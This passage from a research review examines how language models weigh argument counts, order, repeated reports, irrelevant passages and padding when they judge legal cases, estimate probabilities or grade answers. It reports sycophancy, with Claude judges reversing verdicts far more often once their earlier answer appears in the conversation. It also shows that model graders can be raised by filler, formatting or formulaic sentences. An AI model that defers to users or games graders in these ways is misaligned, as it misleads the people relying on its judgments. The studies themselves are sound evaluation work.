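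Claude's submissions contained 4.29 arguments on average, compared with 3.77 for GPT-5.1, 3.70 for GPT-4o and 3.51 for Gemini, so the side with more arguments was often the side Claude had written for. A judge that tended to rule against Claude's submissions because of something else in the writing would appear to penalize long lists of arguments.

The judges may also have favoured submissions that resembled their own writing. Gemini wrote the fewest arguments as an advocate and tended to rule against the longer list as a judge. Claude wrote the most, and Claude judges tended to rule for the longer list. A preference for familiar writing would explain both results even if the number of arguments had no effect on either model's rulings. It would not explain the Qwen results, because no Qwen model acted as an advocate. Adding the advocate's identity to the regression would help to test this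 explanation.

The strength of the case is another possible cause. A party with a decisive argument may need only that one, while its opponent tries several. A capable judge that recognised the decisive argument would then often rule against the longer list, even if the extra arguments did not dilute the stronger ones. This is plausible because the judges often favoured the same party whoever wrote the submissions. Gemini 3 Pro significantly favoured one party in 73% to 80% of the cases. With only 15 cases, its whole result could come from a few in which the better side needed fewer arguments.

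The word limit makes the comparison even less like padding. A 300-word submission has 100 words for each of three arguments but only 60 for each of five. If the side with five loses, the reason may be that its arguments were underdeveloped. Someone who pads an argument normally leaves the main reason at full length and adds to it. But because of the limit, submissions with more arguments were probably not much longer, so length bias cannot easily explain why the Qwen judges favoured them.

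The argument counts are uncertain. Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions and agreed on the number for only one. One assistant consistently counted fewer than the other, so they may still have agreed on which of two submissions had more. Suttle settled each disagreement by choosing between their counts. Claude's counts had a correlation of 0.55 with the final counts, which means the two sets shared about 30% of their variation.

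Random counting errors would usually hide an effect rather than create one, but a systematic error could create one. If Claude was more likely to count points that the writer introduced with "first" and "second", the judges may have been responding to this explicit numbering rather than to the number of reasons.

### What a controlled version would change

All these problems arise because the advocates chose how many arguments to make. The existing submissions would allow a better comparison, because each advocate wrote five for the same side of the same case from the same prompt. Comparing those five with one another would hold the author and the strength of the case constant, but it would not remove the effect of the word limit. To remove that effect, an experimenter would have to add a weak point to one submission and change nothing else.

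Suttle and Lillis did run a controlled test of the quality of reasons. They had each of two advocates argue against itself before four judges, with one side written from the facts alone and the other written after reading the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed side won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the 68% result was significant by itself. The benefit was modest, but the researchers decided which side got the extra information, so it is much clearer what caused this benefit than what caused the effect of argument count.

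A controlled test of weak points would also need a way to decide which points are weak, which may be hard in law. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two submissions for the same party would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than if they had guessed. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, although the model judges consistently did.

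Such a test may be easier to build from short arguments on contested public questions, but an experimenter should first test each argument alone, because some may backfire. In *MillStone*, which sets the number of arguments on each side, Llama-3.1-8B's support for banning TikTok rose by 12.2% when it was given only arguments against a ban. Arguments that backfire could weaken a stronger case without any averaging, as the weak points in Obermaier and Koch's railway experiment may have done.

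Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models between three and seven one-sentence arguments for one side of each of 30 political, religious and historical questions. The arguments moved answers towards that side, but there was no clear trend with the number of arguments that held across models and settings. Each question had its own fixed list, so even with short arguments, the effect of their number can't be separated from differences between the questions. Answers to a question with seven arguments may have been harder to shift than answers to one with three.

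In a control that is more informative about irrelevant points, the same experiment replaced the arguments with ones written for other questions. When Llama-3.3-70B read the proper arguments in a single paragraph, the share of questions on which it agreed with the suggested view rose from 3% to 47%. With arguments from other questions, the share was 3% or lower. At least for this model and format, several sentences of irrelevant argument did not raise agreement. Cisneros-Velarde's control did not test whether irrelevant arguments have an effect when they accompany good ones.

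### Kinds of argument and where they appear

Suttle and Lillis also classified the first, last and main argument in each submission. An argument could concern the wording of the law ("text"), its aim ("purpose"), its fit with the rest of the legal system ("systemic") or earlier decisions ("precedent"). The table shows regression coefficients for all 20 judges together. Each coefficient is relative to a text argument in the same role.

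| Kind of argument | As first argument | As last argument | As main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | +0.106 | −0.121 | −0.438 |
| Systemic | −0.047 | +0.199 | −0.228 |
| Precedent | +0.234 | −0.169 | −0.252 |

Eight of the nine differences are significant. The largest is for submissions that relied mainly on the law's purpose. If a submission based on the text would win half the time, an otherwise similar one based on purpose would win about 39% of the time.

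This does not mean that advocates should avoid arguing from purpose. Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to it when the text and the precedents are against them, in which case they lose because their position is weak, not because they argue from purpose. The result may also depend, again, on which model is the advocate. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others.

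The labels are also unreliable. Claude assigned them, and it matched the reference labels for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and only 50% of main arguments. Even accurate labels would identify the kind of argument, not its strength. An opening appeal to precedent can be strong or weak, so an advocate cannot use the coefficients to work out where a weak point would do least harm.

Suttle and Lillis found little benefit from mixing kinds of argument. Submissions with at least two kinds of argument did slightly better than expected before 15 of the 20 judges, but the difference was significant for only three and never exceeded 4%. Variety is at best a rough sign that a submission's points are not redundant, because two arguments of the same kind, such as two from the text, can be quite different.

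### Reversing the parties

In a follow-up test, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, with the order of the parties and their submissions reversed. The reversal changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced the discontinued Gemini 3 Pro, and highest for GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning, where it was close to the 50% expected from random verdicts.

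Based on the figures in the results table, five judges significantly favoured the party presented second, and two significantly favoured the party presented first. The paper's text also lists Gemini as biased, but Gemini chose the first party in 51.3% of trials, which is not significantly different from half.

Some verdicts change for reasons other than the order of the arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 questions drawn from real cases. The models sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even at the setting that makes their output as repeatable as possible.

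Suttle and Lillis therefore measured how often each judge gave its most common answer when it read no submissions, and conclude that in almost all cases reversing the order caused substantially more variation than this. But a judge that gives its usual answer 92% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro with the large thinking budget did, will give a different verdict when a trial is repeated 8% to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, so the order may have had no effect. The same is true of GPT-5.1 on low reasoning. The order does seem to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the large budget. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so at most 6% of its verdicts would change by chance, but reversing the order changed 18%.

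Sensitivity to order can easily outweigh an effect as small as that of the number of arguments. Order probably did not create that effect, because the advocates took sides at random, so no advocate's longer lists would always have come first. A small test of padding would still need to use both orders, as Shaw and colleagues did.

### Hearing one side or both

The main experiment measures persuasion by how much the better advocate gains. A judge can therefore score low either because it sticks to its own view of the case or because it cannot tell which submission is better. Suttle and Lillis separated these possibilities by removing one of the advocates.

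Each judge first decided the cases from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received a submission by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. In one version the judge did not see its earlier answer, and in the other the conversation included that answer and a user replied with the submission. The table compares some of the judges. The two-sided figures come from trials in which the advocates had not read the real lawyers' arguments.

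| Judge | Two sides: better advocate's average win rate | One side: verdict changed, earlier answer hidden | One side: verdict changed, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large thinking budget | 60.3% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17% | 11% |
| Magistral | 60.9% | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for one side), large thinking budget | 61.0% | 7% | 10% |
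| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 68.5% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 69.5% | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5-nano and Magistral seemed as hard to persuade as the strongest models when given both sides' arguments, but they changed their verdicts most of the time when given only one side's. Suttle and Lillis infer that these small models have trouble telling competing arguments apart, and that their verdicts in the two-sided trials were partly random. Chance also slightly inflates the two-sided figures. With about 100 trials for each pair of advocates, a judge deciding at random would give the luckier advocate an average win rate of about 54%.

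*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also found that model judges' decisions matched their prior views less often after hearing a single advocate than after either of two forms of debate. With a single advocate, the decisions matched 77.7% of the time on average.

Claude changed its verdicts much more often when its earlier answer was in the conversation. Sonnet changed 11% of its verdicts when the answer was hidden and 55% when it was shown, and Haiku with thinking turned off went from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user. GPT-5.1 and the larger open models, however, changed their verdicts less often when their earlier answers were shown.

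These differences limit what we can learn about padding from the argument counts. A user who pads a moral argument in a chat is usually the only advocate, while all the counts come from trials with two. Gemini tends to rule against the side with the longer list, perhaps because it compares the two submissions and rates the longer list lower. With no second submission to compare, the same extra points might make no difference.

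### From legal to moral arguments

Hard appeals resemble moral disputes because informed people disagree about them, nobody can look up the answer, and the judge has to weigh different kinds of reasons. They are closer to Anna's choice between a promise and a stranger's life than exam questions are, since an exam question has one correct answer, which a model may have learned in training.

However, extra arguments often have a different function in law, because a party may be able to win on any one of several grounds. If a contract is invalid because nobody signed it, it makes no difference that the claim of fraud failed. A judge who favours the side with more grounds may therefore be reasoning well. The pharmacy errand only adds a little weight to the first reason for Anna to drive to the hospital, and would not be enough on its own. Lawyers also have a professional reason to raise every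 arguable point, so a weak one is less of a sign of how confident they are than it might be between friends.

The judges' task also differed from moral agreement. Suttle and Lillis asked how a court in a particular country should decide, and a model can answer that without endorsing the outcome. The answer also depends on knowledge of the law. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the advocate's skill made less difference in Irish cases than in American ones. The researchers suggest that models have less knowledge of Irish law and so are less able to identify a good argument about it, though the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40. Moral arguments seldom require such specialised knowledge, so a model that fails to detect a weak point about Irish land law might well detect one about a trip to the pharmacy. Suttle cautions that the findings could change with other kinds of case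 or a different prompt.

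## Repeated and irrelevant evidence measured against the correct probability

Artificial tasks about evidence have a correct answer, whereas nobody can calculate the right level of agreement with a moral argument. Researchers decide how reliable each report in an invented case is, and Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, so they can tell whether a model's answer is too high or too low. This is especially useful for studying repetition, because a model that hardly reacts to a repeated report may have noticed the repeat or may be ignoring evidence in general.

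### What a second report from the same source is worth

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali asked models for the probability that a hidden state was 1 rather than 0. Two sources each had a reading of the state and issued three reports. Each report was correct 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much the three reports from the same source shared errors.

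Suppose three people read the same gauge. If they never misread it but the gauge is right only 65% of the time, they will always agree, and the second and third reports add nothing to the first. If the gauge is always right but each person independently misreads it 35% of the time, three matching reports count as three separate pieces of evidence. In the cases between, both the gauge and the people can be wrong. A second matching report then makes a misreading less likely, but it does nothing to rule out a faulty gauge. A third report adds less than the second, because two matching reports have already made a misreading unlikely.

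The table shows the four levels of dependence, meaning the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. Worth is measured in independent reports, and the last column is calculated from even starting odds.

| Dependence | Source is right | Report misstates its source | Worth of second report | Worth of third report | Worth of all three | Probability after three matching reports |
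|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

In the second row, for example, all three reports can be 1 because the source's reading is 1 and every report is faithful, or because the reading is 0 and every report is wrong. If the state is 1, the probability of three such reports is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387. If the state is 0, it is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, so the three together are equivalent to log 2.87 / log 1.86 = 1.70 independent reports. Even a thousand matching reports from this source would be equivalent to no more than 1.77, because they would only establish the source's reading, which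 is wrong a quarter of the time.

### How four models weighed the reports

The prompt stated all of these probabilities and which reports shared a source, so the models only had to allow for the dependence, not discover it. Each model judged 744 cases at each level. The next table shows how much weight the models gave to three matching reports from one source without any special instruction.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
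|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Opus and Sol each gave 2,976 answers. All but two of Opus's and one of Sol's were within 0.001 of the correct probability.

Haiku over-counted at every level. Its worst error came when the three reports were fully dependent, so the second and third added no information, but Haiku treated them almost like three independent reports. That weight would raise a probability of 50% to 86%, when the correct figure is 65%.

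Luna gave fully dependent reports a weight of just 0.12, but it also gave independent reports only about a quarter of the weight they deserved. In just over half of its answers, it returned the starting probability stated in the prompt. Without a correct answer for comparison, a researcher who tested only repeated reports could easily have mistaken this neglect of evidence for a healthy resistance to repetition.

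The gap between the models may reflect differences in calculation more than in how they treat repeated evidence. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna had their reasoning modes switched off. Haiku could still write out some working. When Shao and colleagues told it not to in a later run, its answers within 0.001 of the correct one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, also had to answer without visible working and gave three fully dependent reports weights of 3.4 and 5.5.

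Each of these fully dependent reports had its own identification number, and in half the cases its own wording, so they were not literal copies. In a separate test at the two middle levels of dependence, the researchers replaced one report with a labelled copy or paraphrase of another. Opus and Sol correctly treated copies and paraphrases alike. When a new report replaced the copy, their probabilities changed by exactly the right amount, while Haiku's changed by 1.2 to 2.8 times the right amount. So Haiku distinguished new reports from labelled copies, even though it over-counted reports that shared a source.

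The experiment compares a model's confidence with the correct probability to measure over-counting and under-counting of evidence. Every prompt contained six reports, so the experiment does not compare padded arguments with unpadded ones and cannot show whether adding a worthless report would lower a model's confidence.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest original report from each source and ignore the others. This is correct when the reports share all their errors, but it discards evidence when they share only some or none of them. For example, if all six reports are independent and give the value 1, a listener who starts at even odds should assign 1 a probability of 98%, but one who follows the instruction assigns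 it only 78%.

The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability. The table shows how the instruction changed the average score, so a positive number means the answers became worse.

| Model | Independent reports | Fully dependent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.0295 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.0140 | −0.0029 |

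The instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they applied it in every case. With independent reports, their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. With fully dependent reports, their answers were already correct, so the instruction could not improve them. It made Haiku more accurate when dependence was 0.6 or 1 and less accurate when dependence was 0 or 0.3.

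Luna improved with independent reports, even though it hardly ever followed the rule. In 415 of those cases, the rule would have given an answer different from the starting probability, and Luna gave that answer once. The instruction seems to have made it attend more to the evidence in general. Its improvement with fully dependent reports was too small to distinguish from chance.

A milder note did almost no harm. In this version, the model was told that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. But the milder note also corrected less error. With fully dependent reports, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.0027, less than a tenth of the reduction from the stricter rule.

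Shao and colleagues cite a similar drawback from *Copies or Sources?* (2026), by Gao and colleagues, which also compares models with an exact probability. Statements about where documents came from reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or one to three percentage points for a judgment near 50%. A warning against repetition can therefore make a model discount material that isn't repeated, much as Zhao and colleagues' warning against misleading arguments told listeners to set aside good ones too.

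### Word-for-word copies

Ordinary text does not specify how much two reports depend on each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models with news reports about invented people, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. The models could call a false claim true, call it false or say they were unsure. Microsoft's Phi-4 called the claim true 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. Gemini Pro called it true 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

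A reader might reasonably take several copies as weak evidence that more than one editor trusted the story, but that seems unlikely to justify such large increases. The effect of wording also differs between models. When the models could not answer "unsure", Gemini Pro accepted reworded reports 100% of the time and exact copies 76%, while Llama 3.2 accepted reworded reports 34% of the time and exact copies 71%. A test of redundant points in a moral argument would therefore need both paraphrases and exact copies, since they may affect the same model differently.

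In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separately measured the effects of repeating a report, adding a speaker and adding an original observation. Models read conflicting evidence about, for example, whether a binder was in the upper or lower cabinet, and had to choose the better-supported answer. The researchers first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same original record, and finally gave the second speaker an independent record. The table shows, for six of the models, how many percentage points each step added to how often the model chose one answer. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

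| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7* | +1.3 | +75.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3* | +9.7* | +27.0* |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0* | −1.3 | +42.3* |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7* | +35.0* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7* | +58.7* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0* | +8.3* | +20.0* |

Independent evidence had the largest effect on every model in the table, as it should. Repetition did not move the models in a consistent direction. Of the 11 models for which Zhang and colleagues could estimate its effect, two moved clearly towards the answer, two moved clearly away from it, and seven did not clearly move either way.

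GPT-6 Sol's fall of 23 points is harder to explain than Claude's rise, because none of the three rules for combining points predicts that an exact repeat will count against the answer it supports. Suspicion of an insistent reporter could cause a fall, but the experiment did not test for this. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version, weighed dependent reports perfectly in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The model may have improved, or it may be more likely to calculate when given a prompt full of probabilities than when given a story about a binder.

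### Unrelated passages and stated confidence

Bayes' rule implies that an irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024. The models answered questions from SciQ (science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and rated their confidence from 0 to 1. They saw no supporting passage in one condition and a passage from a different question in another.

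| Model and questions | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, unrelated passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.851 | 0.714 | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.690 | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.740 | 0.765 | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.925 | 0.861 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.915 | 0.878 | 94.0% | 93.5% |
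| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.924 | 0.890 | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Confidence fell in five of the six comparisons, which looks like dilution and is the opposite of length bias. However, the unrelated passage also changed the answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ fell by 14 percentage points, about as much as its confidence, so the drop in confidence was warranted. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by only three points, on a sample of 200 questions, but its confidence had started far above its accuracy, and the unrelated passage narrowed the gap. Sanborn and colleagues found something similar in people, whose estimates were more accurate when worthless evidence accompanied informative evidence.

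The unrelated passage also replaced the good evidence instead of accompanying it, so the comparison lacks the strong reason that padding is supposed to dilute. In a closer comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the good passage and added sentences that contradicted it, half as many as the passage contained. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's confidence was 0.943 with the good passage alone and 0.945 with the contradictions added. GPT-4o's went from 0.986 to 0.977. Since direct contradictions changed confidence so little, an irrelevant passage added to the good one might have changed it even less.

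That may hold only where a passage more or less states the answer. On the mathematics questions, where the good passage was a chain of reasoning, the contradictions cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 95% to 78%. A moral argument is probably more like a chain of reasoning than a textbook passage that contains the answer. Both models are also far behind current ones, so the size of these changes is a poor guide to how today's models would respond.

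### How much the model's own view counts

The effect of new material also depends on the probability a model already gives each possible answer. Kawada and Kellis studied this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), with more than ten million trials on 12 models. They measured these probabilities before the model saw any outside evidence, and again after a message proposed one of the answers. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator returns 137.

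Their account of the change, for the proposed answer against any other, can be written as

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × strength of the message

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, so that the initial odds count in full. Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by 20. A Bayesian would still favour 127 by 5 to 1. With w at 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 6.3 to 1, and the model favours 137, the wrong answer, by about 3 to 1.

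It is still easier to persuade a model of an answer it already finds plausible than of one it finds absurd. If the model had favoured 127 by only 2 to 1, the same report would have left 137 ahead by 15 to 1. This fits the moral studies, where persuasion and pressure moved verdicts much more on close calls than on clear-cut cases. But a w below 1 means a strong initial view protects a model less than it should.

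An averaging rule would also produce this, because each new point reduces the weight of the opening opinion. If the same discount applied to a message that gave no evidence for either answer, a model that was 80% sure of one of two answers would drop to 64% after reading it, which would be the simplest form of dilution. Kawada and Kellis did not test this case, because their messages always proposed an answer. A message that proposes nothing may not trigger any discount.

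In another of their results, models solving logic problems correctly judged that a proposed solution broke the rules, yet adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters could say which of two sources had the better record about 99% of the time, but swapping the two records changed their choices by four points at most. So a model may well recognise that Anna's trip to the pharmacy is a minor consideration and still give it too much weight in its verdict. Researchers who check that a point is irrelevant or weak by asking the model therefore do not learn how much the point affected the verdict.

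### From reports to moral reasons

Moral arguments have no counterpart to these correct probabilities, but they do have partial dependence, because moral reasons often overlap. Someone might argue that Anna should drive to the hospital because the stranger may die, and also because the stranger's children would lose a parent. Both reasons assume that the stranger will die without her help. If an ambulance is around the corner, both fail together, just as three readings of a faulty gauge do. But the second reason also adds a further harm, the children's loss. A model that gives both reasons full weight may count the danger to the stranger twice, and a model that follows an instruction to count it once may ignore the children. How much the second reason should add is a moral question, so no formula can settle whether the model has over-counted.

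Experimenters can still compare repeated material with new material of the same length. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) does this with evidence for and against 101 debate claims. Some prompts add three copies of a piece of evidence already in the prompt, and others add three different pieces for the same side. Both kinds have the same total amount of text. A model that responded equally to both would be reacting to the amount of text or the number of items. The same design would work with the reasons in a moral argument, although a smaller response to the copies would not show that the model had given them the right weight.

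Restatement is harder to judge because it can clarify a reason as well as repeat it. Zhang and colleagues added a passage just before the question that restated facts already in the prompt, including how often each source had been right. Swapping the sources' records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 percentage point without the restatement and by 25.6 points with it. Irrelevant text in the same position had no such effect, so length and position alone do not explain the change. The model had barely used the records the first time, and the restatement led it to use them rather than count them twice.

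A rise in agreement after a restated moral reason could have the same innocent cause. Researchers could test this by restating bad reasons as well as good ones. If restatement helps a model assess a reason more accurately, it should raise agreement only when the reason is good. A model that counts the reason again would agree more whether the reason is good or bad.

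## Filler in texts that models grade

Grading studies can isolate the effect of padding better than most persuasion experiments, because a researcher can add material to a text and have a model grade both versions. The added material can be ordinary prose, whereas Zhao and colleagues used blank tokens. The rest of the text also stays the same, which it did not in Suttle and Lillis's trials.

However, a high mark does not imply agreement. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, separates a text's quality from its effect on readers, since an argument with false premises can be poor and still convince people. *Belief Engine* (2026) similarly notes that crowd workers' quality ratings for a set of arguments do not establish how much an argument should change anyone's position.

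A small change in the question can alter a model's verdict. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues found that models judge the same claim differently when asked "Is this statement correct?" than when asked "Is this speaker correct?".

### Longer answers with nothing new

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers to 50 questions and then expand each answer without adding new facts. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, general knowledge and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five models then compared the two versions and could choose either or call a tie. Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict.

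The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 36 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 14 scores +0.44. The table gives scores for a minimal prompt, a request for step-by-step analysis, and a combined method. The combined method added a list of criteria to the analysis, showed each pair in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

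| Judge | Version | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | llama-3.3-70b-instruct-maas | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | gemini-2.5-pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | gemini-2.5-flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | claude-sonnet-4@20250514 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

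Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so all five judges are well behind current models. The Gemini and GPT-4o names are aliases that can point to different versions over time. One sentence in the paper still says that all five judges prefer shorter answers, but these corrected figures contradict it.

With only 50 pairs, a judge with no preference that never called a tie would usually score between −0.28 and +0.28 by chance. The minimal-prompt scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly outside that range. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, which is weak evidence that it prefers concise answers.

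Another problem is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so a judge that preferred the longer text in them was preferring the original answer. A judge that chose the original in all 16 pairs and had no preference in the other 34 would score +0.32. That could account for all of Flash's bias and most of Llama's and Gemini Pro's. Scoring the 16 pairs and the other 34 separately would show how much of the bias is a preference for padding.

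As a control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. With the minimal prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o reward a longer answer when the extra text has content. The result is much less informative about the other three judges because, as Soumik acknowledges, a judge that always chose the longer text would also pass this control.

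Asking models to judge more carefully did not reduce their preference for length. Step-by-step analysis left Gemini Pro's score unchanged and raised the other four models' scores, with GPT-4o moving from neutral to a fairly clear preference for the longer answer. The combined method's criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) may have contributed to its high scores, since an expanded answer can easily look more complete and deeper. But step-by-step analysis had most of the same effect without the criteria.

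As with persuasion, reasoning seems to help more when the model can check which answer is right. For *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which one was verifiably better and had a model make the worse one wordier. The judge, Qwen3-4B, scored 73.9 out of 100 for consistency without its thinking mode and 83.5 with it. Thinking also raised its accuracy on ordinary pairs, so it may have become better at finding the right answer rather than at ignoring length.

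### Length in ordinary answers

A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no length bias. It tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on chatbot answers that human experts had already compared. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

This does not refute Soumik's result, because the longer of two ordinary answers may be more thorough or may just ramble, and the effects of thoroughness and rambling could cancel out. The correlations are also surprisingly small. Norman and colleagues put this benchmark at 2,391 pairs, and in a set that size two unrelated quantities would correlate by more than 0.011 roughly half the time. The correlations for all 21 judges were below 0.011, which seems unlikely even though the judges' verdicts overlap.

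*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in several languages, offers a better comparison because it uses cases in which human annotators called two responses equal. When the judge chose one anyway, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, with a range from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Llama 3.3 70B was again among the judges that favoured longer responses most, relative to humans, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less than humans did.

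Formatting can matter more than length. Four of Soumik's judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Padding a moral argument with a new bullet point could therefore raise its mark whatever the bullet point contains, so experimenters should keep the layout the same.

### Repeating an answer in a scored test

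A grader can also score texts one at a time. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied an automated system that scores short written answers from 1 to 5. Students read about a situation, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project, and explain what they would do. The test measures skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, and one of its four areas is social and ethical responsibility. Both researchers work for the company that administers the test.

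They took 545 answers, appended different kinds of text and scored the answers again. Cohen's *d* expresses the change in standard deviations.

| Added text | Average words | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | +0.01 |
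| A formulaic sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | +0.16 |

The system's design probably explains why repetition did not help. GPT-5 models check the answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression then converts these features into a score. Walsh and Ivan built it to reward evidence of the skills, not the quality of the writing. A second copy contains no new behaviour, so it should not raise the score. In contrast, they report that the same duplication raised scores in an earlier automated system by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale.

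That explains why the scores did not rise, but not why they fell by 0.29 points. Walsh and Ivan suggest that duplication made the answers less clear. The models may also have treated an exact copy as a sign that the writer was careless. Averaging does not explain the fall, just as it could not explain GPT-6 Sol's reaction to repeated reports.

The formulaic sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." It is closer to a weak point than to an irrelevant one, because it mentions behaviour that the test rewards. Either adding or averaging could produce the rise in the average score. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that poor answers gained more than good ones, as averaging would imply. But answers already near the maximum of 5 also had little room to rise. Measuring the effect on good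 answers alone would help to separate the two rules, because a mediocre sentence should lower their scores only under averaging.

The system also gave some credit to irrelevant material that showed the right behaviour. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions, the average score fell to 1.69 if the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 if it tested the same one. Similarly, a point that sounds compassionate but has no bearing on the conclusion could raise a moral argument's score if the grader rewards signs of compassion.

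### Criteria, answer keys and fixed evidence

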